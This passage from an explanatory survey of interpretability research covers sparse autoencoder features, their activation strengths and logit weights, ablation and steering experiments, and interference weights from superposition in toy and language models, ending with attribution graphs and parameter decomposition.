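Templeton and colleagues could not use character-based scores for most of the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, because there is no simple formula for whether a text is about neuroscience. Instead, they asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well a description of a feature fitted the text that activated it:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage |
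| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the activating text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the activating text, or related to the passage nearby |
| 3 | It clearly identifies the activating text |

They did this for about 1,000 activations of each of four features, which represented the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Strong activations consistently got high ratings, and ratings fell as activations weakened. The researchers had chosen these features because they were straightforward to interpret, and they checked some of the ratings by hand.

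These ratings come closer to measuring intensity than the Arabic results do, because they reflect how closely the text is related to the concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on references to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. A passage about Alcatraz is clearly about Alcatraz, so low confidence about the current subject doesn't explain a weak activation there. But after a passage about one San Francisco landmark, the next sentence is more likely to mention another, so the feature could represent the model's confidence that the bridge is about to come up.

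Templeton and colleagues consider that weak activations may occur because activation strength measures confidence, or because features respond more strongly to central examples of a concept. They also mention errors in the dictionary, interference between features, and descriptions that don't quite match what the feature does. It can be hard to tell which explanation is right. For example, the transit feature, which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, also fires weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for certain mechanical parts. That could be interference, or the feature could represent a broader concept of things that pass through other things.

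Sensitivity was harder to measure, because nobody has an unbiased way to generate texts about an abstract concept. As a basic check, the researchers used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In each, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any learned feature. This shows that the feature isn't tied to the English name, but it doesn't test whether different activation strengths have different meanings.

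In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. For each of 17,455 learned features, they measured clarity, which is how visually similar the feature's most strongly activating images are. Across features, clarity had a correlation of 0.75 with activation strength on the top 20 images. Features with higher peak activations therefore tend to have more coherent top images, but this comparison between features doesn't show that a given feature becomes more reliable as its activation rises. Clarity also ignores weak activations, so a feature that fires weakly on many unrelated images could still get a perfect score.

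Some users of sparse autoencoders prefer to ignore activation strength. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses learned features to find differences between groups of texts, such as answers to open-ended survey questions. By default, Carlson records only whether a feature fires anywhere in a text, because strength is not yet "a well-understood or highly interpretable quantitative property". The September 2026 draft still includes this warning. He does use strength to choose examples for a language model that describes the features, because this produces better descriptions.

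Ignoring activation strength leads to errors when weak activations are less reliable. A cut-off at zero would count the Arabic feature's weakest activations, only a quarter of which are on Arabic tokens, the same as those above 5, where 98 per cent are. A feature is also more likely to fire by mistake somewhere in a long text. A higher cut-off would remove many of these errors without anyone having to decide whether strength represents intensity or confidence, but it would also miss texts in which the concept appears only weakly.

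## Logit weights: what a feature makes the model predict

Activation strength describes how a learned feature responds to text. The third observation that Bricken and colleagues cited is about how the feature affects the model's predictions. They calculated how much each feature raises or lowers the logit of every token in the vocabulary, and found that these logit weights mostly made sense.

### From a direction to a weight for every token

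The logit weights of learned feature i are

wᵢ = dᵢ W_down π L W_unembed

From left to right, the product follows the feature's direction out of the MLP layer and through the rest of the one-layer model:

| Factor | Size | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| dᵢ | 512 numbers | The feature's direction among the neurons |
| W_down | 512 × 128 | Turns neuron activations into the MLP block's output, which the model adds to the residual stream |
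| π | 128 × 128 | Subtracts the mean of the 128 entries from each of them |
| L | 128 × 128, diagonal | Rescales each entry |
| W_unembed | 128 × vocabulary size | Turns the 128 entries into one logit per token |

The factors π and L stand in for layer normalisation, which the model applies to the residual stream before it computes the logits. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides them by their standard deviation and multiplies each by a learned constant. The division isn't linear, because the standard deviation depends on everything in the stream, including the feature itself. Bricken and colleagues approximated it with a fixed rescaling. If the scale is wrong, all of a feature's logit weights are wrong by the same factor, so their order is still right.

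Only the differences between a feature's logit weights affect the model's predictions. To turn logits into probabilities, the model takes the exponential of each one and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. Because the weights have no natural zero, the researchers shifted them so that each feature's median weight is zero. A token's weight therefore measures how much the feature raises or lowers its logit relative to that of a typical token in the vocabulary.

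A token with a weight of zero can still become less likely. Suppose the tokens in a group each have a weight of 1 and a combined probability of 2 per cent, while all other tokens have a weight of 0. An activation of 5 multiplies the group's odds by e⁵, or about 148, and raises its probability to 75 per cent. The combined probability of the other tokens falls from 98 to 25 per cent.

### A large group at zero and a small one far to the right

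A histogram of the Arabic feature's logit weights has a large peak at zero and a much smaller one far to the right. The tokens in the small peak are Arabic characters and pieces of them. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into its bytes, the first is often D8 or D9, and the feature strongly raises the logits of both.

The Hebrew feature has the same two peaks, with Hebrew characters and the byte D7 on the right. A companion feature fires on D7 and makes the model predict the bytes that complete the character. The DNA feature's top tokens are all combinations of the four letters, such as "AGT" and "GCC". Bricken and colleagues think the central peak is mostly interference.

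The logit weights of individual neurons are much less clear. The neuron whose activity best matches the Arabic feature favours many Russian and Korean tokens. Its weights for Arabic tokens are only slightly positive on the whole, and some are negative.

The base64 feature also has a separate group of tokens on the right, but the weights change more gradually between the two groups. An Arabic character occurs almost only in Arabic script, whereas "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. If "fr" and "zf" are equally common in base64 but "fr" is 50 times as common in text overall, the model already gives "fr" a higher probability before the feature acts. The feature then has to raise the logit of "fr" by ln 50, or about 3.9, less than the logit of "zf". A well-trained model should have a continuous range of weights here, since English letters can also appear in base64.

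Features like these predict more of what triggered them, because Arabic text usually continues in Arabic. Others predict tokens different from those that triggered them. In the smallest dictionary, for example, one feature fires on the capitalised words in names of programming constants like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE and another fires on the underscores, and each favours the tokens that trigger the other. Logit weights can also explain activations that look odd on their own. The feature for "the" in mathematical writing also fires on "special" and "this". Its logit weights favour words such as "denominator" and "latter", which suggests that it predicts the rest of a noun phrase, which can follow any of the three words.

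### Why this is stronger evidence than interpretable activations

A feature that fires on Arabic might show only that the text contained Arabic, since patterns in the text can survive even in a random network. But the autoencoder learned without access to W_down or W_unembed, so nothing in its training would make a direction that fires on Arabic also make Arabic tokens more likely.

The match between what triggers a feature and what it predicts must therefore come from the trained model. But this doesn't show that the autoencoder has found exactly the right direction. The language model is trained to predict Arabic characters in Arabic text, so the layer's activations on such text should, on average, raise the logits of Arabic tokens. Any direction that roughly captures how these activations differ from others would probably have high logit weights for Arabic tokens, even if it wasn't exactly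 the direction the model uses.

Bricken and colleagues used Claude's written explanations to test more features than they could inspect by hand. They gave Claude a feature's explanation and 100 tokens, and asked whether each token would plausibly come next when the feature fired. Half of the tokens were random, and half were among those with the largest logit weights. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time on average for learned features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The median neuron scored only 53 per cent, so some neurons must have scored well above the median.

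If Claude recognised a share s of the favoured tokens and never accepted a random one, its accuracy would be (1 + s)/2. An accuracy of 74 per cent would then mean that it recognised 48 per cent of the tokens favoured by learned features. For neurons, the share would be 16 per cent.

The test was not fully independent, because Claude saw each feature's ten most favoured tokens, along with the text that activated the feature, when it wrote the explanations. The test left out those ten tokens and used roughly the next fifty. An explanation based only on the ten tokens could therefore do well, even if the feature fired on something unrelated. A stricter test would use explanations written only from the activating text.

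The result still depends on what the model learned, since the median score was 50 per cent in the copy with shuffled weights. Claude's scores for predicting activations were less clear-cut. The shuffled copy had many single-token features, which gave it a higher median than the trained model, but the trained model did better on the remaining features.

### Removing a feature or forcing it on

Logit weights could exaggerate how much the model relies on a feature. The weights might be too small to matter once multiplied by real activation strengths, or the feature might fire only where other features have made the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely. The approximation of layer normalisation might also be poor.

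Ablation, which means removing a feature and observing the effect, avoids these problems because it uses the actual model. The researchers ran the model up to the MLP layer, replaced each activation vector x with

x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

and let the model finish its computation. This leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In one short passage, the Arabic feature was active on every token. Removing it made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script but better at predicting the full stop. In the other examples they displayed, the only tokens that the feature made less likely were also punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

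They also held features at a high value while the model generated text. Given the numbers from 1 to 10, the model would normally continue the list, but with the Arabic feature fixed at its highest observed value, it generated text that fitted the feature's interpretation. The feature would hardly ever be that active in the middle of a list of numbers. This experiment shows how the direction can change the output, whereas ablation shows what the feature contributed on real text.

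### Sensible weights without superposition

These tests show that learned features affect predictions as expected, but such effects are easy to find in a one-layer model because the path from its features to the output is almost linear.

The tests also can't distinguish a single feature of the network from a combination. Take the earlier example of a layer with 33 perpendicular features and a dictionary of 528 pairs. A pair has the direction (dᵢ + dⱼ)/√2 and the strength √2 when it is active. Multiplying by the same matrices gives its effect on the logits:

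√2 × (wᵢ + wⱼ)/√2 = wᵢ + wⱼ

As with "the in physics", such a sum is largest for tokens that fit both features, so a human rater would find these logit weights sensible. Removing the pair or forcing it on would also have the expected effect. So all 528 pairs could pass every test in this section, even though the layer has no superposition.

Another reason logit weights reveal little about how many features fit into the 512-dimensional layer is that W_down reduces 512 numbers to 128. At least 384 of the dimensions (after a suitable rotation) therefore have no effect on the output. Two features that differ only along those dimensions have identical logit weights.

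### The direct path in deeper models

In a deep model, later layers can also read a feature and write something new into the residual stream. The feature's effect on the output is then its direct effect, which the logit weights approximate, plus its indirect effects through those layers. The "logit lens" applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to a vector from an earlier layer. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues instead tested a feature's influence by changing its activation and observing the model's behaviour, which includes the indirect effects.

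In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated the direct path for public dictionaries of two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They called a learned feature semantic if the ten tokens it favoured most had similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24 per cent of features in the smaller Gemma model and 26 per cent in the larger one met all three criteria.

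These shares depend heavily on the thresholds. Liu and Deng used the median of each measure in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Loosening the thresholds to the 25th percentile raised the share to about 50 per cent in both Gemma models, and tightening them by the same amount instead lowered it to 10 per cent. The spelling criterion would probably also exclude features whose predictions are sensible but varied, such as the one that favours "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem".

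The pattern across layers barely changed with the thresholds. In both Gemma models, semantic features were common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama, their share was close to zero in the early layers and rose to over 50 per cent at the end.

Liu and Deng also removed 100 semantic features per layer, one at a time, from the larger Gemma model and Llama. They measured the change in the logit of the token that each feature favoured most. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a non-semantic feature that fired on the same token and had a direction of nearly equal length. In the larger Gemma model, the effect was greatest in the last layer they tested, where few later layers remain to alter it.

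But the comparison favours the semantic features. Liu and Deng chose the text on which each semantic feature was most active without matching the activation strength of the other feature, so removing the semantic one probably took away a longer vector. They also compared changes in the logit of the semantic feature's top token, which there was no particular reason to expect the other feature to affect, and they reported the size of the change without its sign. Their second measure, the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the removal, covers the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't depend on the choice of token. Its median was between 0.02 and 0.38 for semantic features and between 0.0001 and 0.005 for the others. The experiment shows that semantic features affect the tokens identified through the direct path, but without matched activation strengths it is less informative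 about how much more they matter than other features.

Many features with no recognisable group of favoured tokens may affect attention instead. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to take information from by comparing a "query" from the current token with "keys" from the earlier ones. Liu and Deng simulated this comparison between learned features. In the larger Gemma model, 54 per cent of features would give more than 95 per cent of their attention to ten others in at least one head, compared with 10 per cent in Llama. Removing a feature with such concentrated attention typically changed the head's attention about a hundred times as much as removing a comparison feature did. Logit weights don't measure this effect, so a feature without sensible logit weights may still have a clear function.

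### Input features and output features

Sensible logit weights can also be misleading in early layers. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished input features, which mainly record what the model has just read, from output features, which mainly influence what it produces. They began with the 20 tokens that a feature favours most by the direct path. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they greatly amplified the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculated

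(1 − r/V) × p

for the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, where r is its rank among all V tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability.

They scored 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored highly on both, so the match Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model, between what activates a feature and what it makes the model predict, is not typical of single learned features in these models.

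One feature in layer 8 has "primary" and its variants as its top tokens. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has "hair" and its variants as its top tokens, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With moderate amplification, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

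The "primary" feature probably has such clear logit weights because Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. A direction that represents "the current token is 'primary'" therefore tends to favour "primary" as the next token by the direct path, regardless of how later layers use it. Llama has separate matrices, which explains why its early features don't match a coherent group of tokens in the output matrix. When Liu and Deng compared those features with the input matrix instead, many did match one. Clear logit weights in an early layer of Gemma are therefore weak evidence that a feature promotes those tokens.

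This is compatible with the changes Liu and Deng measured in early layers. In layer 5 of the larger Gemma model, removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 1.36. That changes the token's odds about fourfold, but a token with a one-in-a-million probability would still be very unlikely.

### Predicting effects from activating text

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter version of the test with Claude's explanations to deeper models. They took descriptions based only on the text that activates a feature and tested whether they matched the feature's effects. They amplified the feature while the model generated text, then did the same with two randomly chosen features. A language model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so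 guessing would succeed a third of the time.

For features from Gemma-2's residual stream, descriptions based on activating text succeeded 49 per cent of the time, and those based on logit weights succeeded 57 per cent of the time. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right texts, it recognised them for about 24 per cent of features using the first kind of description and 35 per cent using the second. Knowing what triggers a feature therefore gives some information about its effect, but for most features not enough to pick out that effect from three options. The authors describe the test as fairly noisy, and amplified text can be hard to judge, so some of the failures may not be due to the descriptions.

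Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature fires on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. This makes sense if the feature helps the model predict phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A mismatch between input and output can therefore be informative, rather than a sign that the autoencoder has failed. But the sample included only features whose input and output descriptions had both passed accuracy tests, so the share with no clear relation between the two is probably higher in the whole dictionary.

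They also used output descriptions to look for text that would activate seemingly dead features in Gemma-2. They tried 1,600 prompts for each feature, some written from the descriptions and others assembled from the tokens that the feature favoured or suppressed. In the residual stream, 62 per cent of the dead features fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9 per cent in MLP layers. Testing the same number of random prompts would show how much of this success was due to the logit weights. Many features that count as dead in one sample of text can still fire on other text.

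The gap between a feature's triggers and its effects matters for steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what a model writes. Arad and colleagues used their output score to discard unsuitable features before testing the rest on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both cases.

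*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, across several methods and tasks, choosing the features whose activations best match a behaviour is not the most effective way to steer. It suggests including split features, whose directions are similar to that of a simple classifier trained to recognise the behaviour. When a dictionary splits one property among several features, removing or amplifying only one of them may reveal only part of how the model uses that property.

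## Interference weights: effects that look like noise

The Arabic feature has large logit weights for Arabic tokens and small ones for nearly everything else. The fourth observation Bricken and colleagues cited concerns these small weights. They suspected that most of them serve no purpose and exist only because features overlap. Their main evidence came from comparing two copies of the same model.

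### One feature in two models

The second copy of the one-layer model, which started from different random weights, also has a learned feature for Arabic script. The activations of the two features correlate at 0.91 over about 41 million tokens, but their logit weights correlate at only 0.23.

Bricken and colleagues plotted each token in the vocabulary as a point, with its logit weight in one model on the horizontal axis and its weight in the other on the vertical axis. Arabic tokens cluster at the top right, so both features strongly promote them. The other tokens form an almost round cloud in the middle, so their weights in one model barely predict their weights in the other.

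Such a cloud can produce a low correlation even if the models agree completely about Arabic. Suppose both models give 1 per cent of tokens an extra weight of h, and every token's weight also has a random part with standard deviation σ, independent between the models. The correlation is then

0.0099h² / (0.0099h² + σ²)

If h is 5.5 times σ, this comes to 0.23, although the models agree exactly on which tokens to promote and by how much.

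A more extreme case is a pair of features that fire on abbreviations for the journal PLOS ONE, such as "pone" in the citation "@pone.0082392". Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both features predict the full stop that comes next, which is the only token with a large weight in both models. One token among tens of thousands barely affects the correlation, so its sign depends on the cloud of other tokens. Each model computes all the weights in the cloud from the same 128 entries of the residual stream, so the weights aren't independent, and a small negative correlation could easily arise by chance.

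The same disagreement is widespread in the rest of the dictionary. The logit weights of matched features from the two copies were often much less similar than their activations.

The researchers wanted a more direct measure of a feature's effect on the predictions. For each token in a sample of text, they multiplied the feature's activation strength by its logit weight for the token that came next. If the PLOS feature has a strength of 4 on "pone" and a weight of 2 for the full stop that follows, the score is 8. They then correlated these scores between the two models. Features with similar activations also had similar scores, so they helped to predict the same tokens.

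This agreement wasn't guaranteed. If the weights for the tokens that came next had been as unrelated as those in the cloud, their signs would have differed about half the time and the scores wouldn't have matched. But the measure restores agreement mainly because it excludes the cloud. It leaves out a feature's effects on tokens that don't come next, even though raising their logits lowers the correct token's probability.

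### How overlap produces unwanted weights

Suppose feature 2 should raise the logit of token B by 1 per unit of activation. The model can do this by giving B a reading vector equal to d₂, the direction of feature 2. If the direction of feature 1 has an inner product of 0.2 with d₂, then feature 1 also raises the logit of B by 0.2 per unit of activation, even if the two are unrelated.

Usually, several features should promote the same token. With 50 of them, the reading vector for B could be the sum of their 50 directions, and the unwanted weight of feature 1 is then the sum of its overlaps with all 50. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√512, or 0.044, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The sum of 50 such overlaps has a typical size of

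√50 / √512 ≈ 0.31

This is almost a third of the intended weight, and it applies to every feature that should have no effect on B. The 50 features that should promote B have weights of 1, plus or minus a similar error. Interference could be larger in the one-layer model, because its path to the logits passes through a residual stream with only 128 dimensions. If the overlaps there are random, the same calculation gives about 0.6.

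A better reading vector hardly reduces the interference. The vector has only 512 numbers, but they have to produce the right weights for 4,096 features (50 ones and 4,046 zeros). For random feature directions, the vector with the smallest total squared error reduces the typical unwanted weight from 31 to 29 per cent of the intended weights. It also shrinks the intended weights to about an eighth of their target.

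Real feature directions aren't random, though. Prieto and colleagues found in their toy networks that features that occur together can overlap in ways that help the network. Some small weights would then be useful, and might well be similar in two copies of a model. The base64 feature may have weights of this kind. Bricken and colleagues think its central peak is mainly interference, but the peak's right side contains more tokens that are neutral or slightly typical of base64.

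If overlap between features causes the unwanted weights, they should form a roughly symmetrical peak around zero. The position of the peak in the one-layer model is not evidence for this, because the researchers had shifted each feature's median weight to zero. The unwanted weights should also differ between random seeds, since each training run arrives at different directions. Removing them should leave the loss unchanged or reduce it, and they should disappear if every feature gets its own dimension. The weights did differ between seeds in the two copies of the one-layer model, but the other predictions are easier to test in a network where the intended weights are known.

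### A toy network with known connections

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) built such a network in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. All three had worked on the 2023 paper. They describe the work as an informal note, to be treated like preliminary results a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting, and they have low confidence in all of its claims.

They reused the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it, but studied the connections from inputs to outputs rather than the feature directions. Each output should copy only its own input, so the virtual weights (the entries of U = WᵀW) should be 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else.

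The simplest version has 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2 per cent of inputs. Only 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights have a purpose. If all 100 feature directions have length one, the other 9,900 weights can't all be small, because their root-mean-square size is at least 0.20 however the directions are arranged.

To find which weights help the network, the researchers set each one to zero and recorded the change in the loss. The histogram of the weights resembles that of the Hebrew feature in the language model, with a large peak of weights that don't help and a small group of useful weights to its right. The researchers also trained a second network from a different seed and plotted its weights against those of the first. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, and the rest were unrelated between the two.

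Training had been stopped early because this matched the language model better. In fully trained networks, the useful weights agreed perfectly between seeds. The interference weights became more structured but still didn't agree. The distribution of interference weights also depends on the data. In a related set of fully trained networks, features that were active on a quarter of inputs produced weights with the regular angles of a pentagon. When features were active on only 0.1 per cent of inputs, the weights had no neat geometry, but no interference weight exceeded a certain limit.

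Another experiment used two groups of 100 features that never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were large and negative. One would expect this if training allows overlap where it does little harm.

These experiments show that superposition can produce the patterns in the one-layer language model. They are weaker evidence that it did, because the researchers looked for a toy network that matched. The researchers also stopped training the toy network early, which makes the comparison awkward because Bricken and colleagues trained their language model for far longer than its size required.

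The simple network also makes interference too easy to recognise, because all the useful weights are large. In the base64 feature, useful and useless weights overlap in size. Olah and colleagues therefore replaced the copying task with one that has connections of different strengths:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

The network again has to compress x and compute y from the compressed version, this time with separate weights for the two steps. The matrix A connects 128 features in 8 blocks of 16. Only features in the same block can be connected, and about a tenth of these possible connections exist, with random strengths between 0 and 1. This gives about 205 intended weights out of 16,384. Every entry of v is −0.1, each input feature is active 30 per cent of the time, and the network has only 16 dimensions.

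In this network, real and interference weights did overlap. But suitable settings were hard to find, and the researchers found none for which the pattern lasted until training converged.

### Separating real weights from interference

Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define an interference weight. In the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, the weight the model would learn if every feature had its own dimension. In the second, the whole weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. Suppose a connection should have a weight of 1 but overlap raises it to 1.3. By the first definition, 0.3 of the weight is interference, while by the second all 1.3 is real, because removing it would raise the loss.

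In principle, one could find the ideal weights by giving every feature its own dimension and continuing to train. But the learned features are rarely perfectly clean, so some of the unwanted weights may be slightly useful to the model. Training could also create new superposition in the larger model, or add connections that the original had no room for. The researchers instead suggest learning which virtual weights to switch off, with a small penalty for every weight that stays on.

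Both definitions take too much computation to apply to large models. With 10 million features, there are 100 trillion possible connections between pairs, and the removal test requires measuring the loss separately for each one.

Keeping only the large weights would take much less computation, but it works badly when real and interference weights overlap in size. Suppose 1 in 80 weights is real, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Only 22 per cent of the weights above 0.5 are real. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 increases this share to 70 per cent but discards three quarters of the real weights.

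Olah and colleagues tested this method and three other inexpensive scores on their toy network. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give formulas for them. Here xⱼ is the activation of the source feature, yᵢ is that of the target, and [yᵢ > 0] is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise:

| Score | Formula | Ranks a connection highly if |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | Uᵢⱼ | its weight is large |
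| Expected attribution | Uᵢⱼ × average of xⱼ[yᵢ > 0] | its average effect is large |
| Target-weighted attribution | Uᵢⱼ × average of xⱼyᵢ ÷ average of yᵢ | it has large effects on a strongly active target |
| Frequency | share of inputs with xⱼ > 0 and yᵢ > 0 | source and target are often active together |

The researchers counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They didn't think the share of real weights a score finds was the best measure of success, because missing one important weight is worse than missing many trivial ones. When they instead added up the selected weights' effects on the loss, the results looked much more promising.

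But removing weights one at a time can mislead. Suppose two features that usually occur together have interference weights of 0.3 and −0.3 to the same output. These weights cancel out, so removing both does no harm, but the removal test would count each as real because removing it alone makes the predictions worse.

Arora and colleagues address this by testing many weights together. Their method gives every virtual weight a score, starting at zero. At each training step, it picks a random number k and turns the scores into multipliers between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It then multiplies each weight by its multiplier, computes the loss and adjusts the scores to reduce it. Because k keeps changing, the resulting ranking works for any number of weights. To evaluate the ranking, the researchers keep the k highest-ranked weights, set the others to zero and measure the loss on new data.

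On a version of the network with 128 features and 16 dimensions, the method clearly outperformed the four simple scores, even by the measures used in the 2025 note. Removing the right number of weights reduced the loss below that of the complete network. This confirms that interference weights as a group can make the toy network's predictions worse.

The network generally couldn't have made this improvement itself, because its virtual weights have to pass through 16 dimensions, and once some of them are zero, the rest no longer fit through so few. Arora and colleagues could also reproduce the 2025 patterns consistently only by fixing the compression step at random values, so their network couldn't arrange its directions to keep the interference harmless, as a language model can during training. Finally, a weight that lowers the loss isn't always an intended one, and a different method, based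 on gradients, was better at identifying the connections that really exist in A.

### Weights that training has no reason to control

Bricken and colleagues themselves suggest another explanation for the disagreement between the two copies. A feature's effect on a token hardly matters if other parts of the model have already made that token very unlikely. Training would then leave the feature's weight for that token at an arbitrary value that depends on the seed, even in a model with no superposition.

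An unwanted weight barely raises the loss if its token is implausible. Suppose a feature with strength 5 has an unwanted weight of 0.31 for some token. Together they multiply the token's odds by e^1.55, or about 4.7. If the token's probability was 10 per cent, the loss rises by about 0.31 whenever a different token comes next. If it was one in a million, the loss rises by only 0.000004. When a different token comes next, the gradient that would correct the weight is also proportional to the unwanted token's probability, so training has almost no effect on the weights of implausible tokens.

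This rival explanation accounts for much of the evidence. It predicts a broad peak of small weights that differ between seeds and contribute nothing to the model's predictions. It also fits the PLOS features, since almost nothing but a full stop can follow "pone" in a citation.

The argument is less convincing after long training, however. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of implausible tokens, and their combined probability may not be negligible. If it is 1 per cent, and the tokens' weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.31, a feature with strength 5 multiplies their combined odds by about 3.3 on average. This adds roughly 0.02 to the loss each time the feature is active at that strength. A model that could set these weights independently would lower its loss by reducing them, and the one-layer model had 100 billion tokens of training in which to do so.

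The one-layer model can't set them independently, but this would be true even if its MLP layer held only 512 features, one per neuron. Their effects would still have to pass through the 128 dimensions of the residual stream, where the 512 directions would overlap and produce interference weights. Olah and colleagues also describe the features as more densely packed in the residual stream than in the MLP layer. Interference weights may therefore be good evidence of superposition in the residual stream, but they are weak evidence of how many features the MLP layer contains.

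Several measurements would help to distinguish overlap from a lack of pressure during training:

| Measurement | If features overlap | If training leaves the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the small weights | The loss falls slightly | The loss stays about the same |
| Compare plausible with implausible tokens | Both have noisy weights | Only implausible tokens have noisy weights |
| Train with a penalty on large weights | Much of the noise remains, because useful weights cause it | The noise shrinks towards zero |
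| Widen the model's layers | The noise shrinks | The noise needn't change |
| Predict each small weight from the overlaps | The predictions are roughly correct | The predictions fail |

The last test is the most direct, but it can easily become circular. A dictionary with more entries than dimensions can usually express any reading vector as a combination of feature directions, so a fit would succeed whatever the cause. Researchers would have to estimate the intended weights separately, for example from how often each token follows text that activates each feature. Varying the width also needs a control, because the usual starting weights are smaller in wider models. Widening only the residual stream while keeping 512 neurons would show how much of the noise comes from the residual stream.

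Both causes could also operate together. Superposition forces some weights to be wrong, and training can tolerate the errors most easily where they have little effect. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes this into account. For two learned features i and j, it is

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the overlap between their directions, πᵢⱼ is how often they are active together, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their strengths when they are. Suppose one pair has an overlap of 0.5 but is active together on only one token in a million, and another has an overlap of 0.05 and is active together on one token in a hundred. If the strengths are similar, the interference is a thousand times greater for the pair with the smaller overlap. Features that never occur together have an interference of zero by this measure, however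 similar their directions are.

Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-160M. In the most constrained ones, training reduced the overlap between features that were active together more than the overlap between other features. Autoencoders with more freedom in their encoders could keep more of the overlap. These results concern the autoencoders' dictionaries rather than the language model itself, and the measure doesn't show whether an interaction is harmful.

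### Why attribution graphs work one prompt at a time

If virtual weights were reliable, researchers could read a model's mechanisms from its weights without running it on any text. They could list every feature that promotes a given token, or every feature in one layer that activates a given feature in the next. Interference makes such lists hard to use. In the toy network with 128 features, there are about 80 possible connections for each intended one, and the ratio is probably much higher in a model with millions of features. Finding the correct features doesn't solve this, because the unwanted weights connect those same features.

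An attribution graph avoids most interference by explaining one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic, describes how to build one for an 18-layer language model. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce a layer's output rather than to rebuild its activations. As Shi and colleagues explain, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If the earlier feature is inactive on a prompt, the effect is zero even if the weight is large.

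The software package *circuit-tracer* therefore computes effects only for features with nonzero activations, input tokens and the transcoders' errors. If 300 out of 10 million features are active on a token, that leaves at most 90,000 pairs of features instead of 100 trillion. Olah and colleagues write that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights.

Two features that are active together can still have an interference weight between them. A weight of 0.05 and an activation of 6 produce an effect of 0.3, but the graph doesn't show whether that effect is useful. Shi and colleagues add that the fixed weight is a property of the transcoders, so it describes the model only as well as the transcoders imitate it. The calculation also treats attention patterns as constant, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. A graph for one prompt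 doesn't show what the model would do on a different one.

Whether an analysis can ignore interference weights depends on its purpose. These weights are real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a model. Olah and colleagues think the weights probably matter much less for judging whether a model is aligned, but they aren't fully convinced. They suggest that a global analysis of models may be possible only if it can ignore these weights.

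### Splitting weights into parts, or training with fewer

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to solve the problem in the weights themselves. It splits a trained model's weight matrices into components, each of which the model needs on only a few inputs. If these components match the computations the model learned, researchers could study them instead of the full table of virtual weights. According to Shi and colleagues, demonstrations of these methods are still smaller in scale than those of activation dictionaries.

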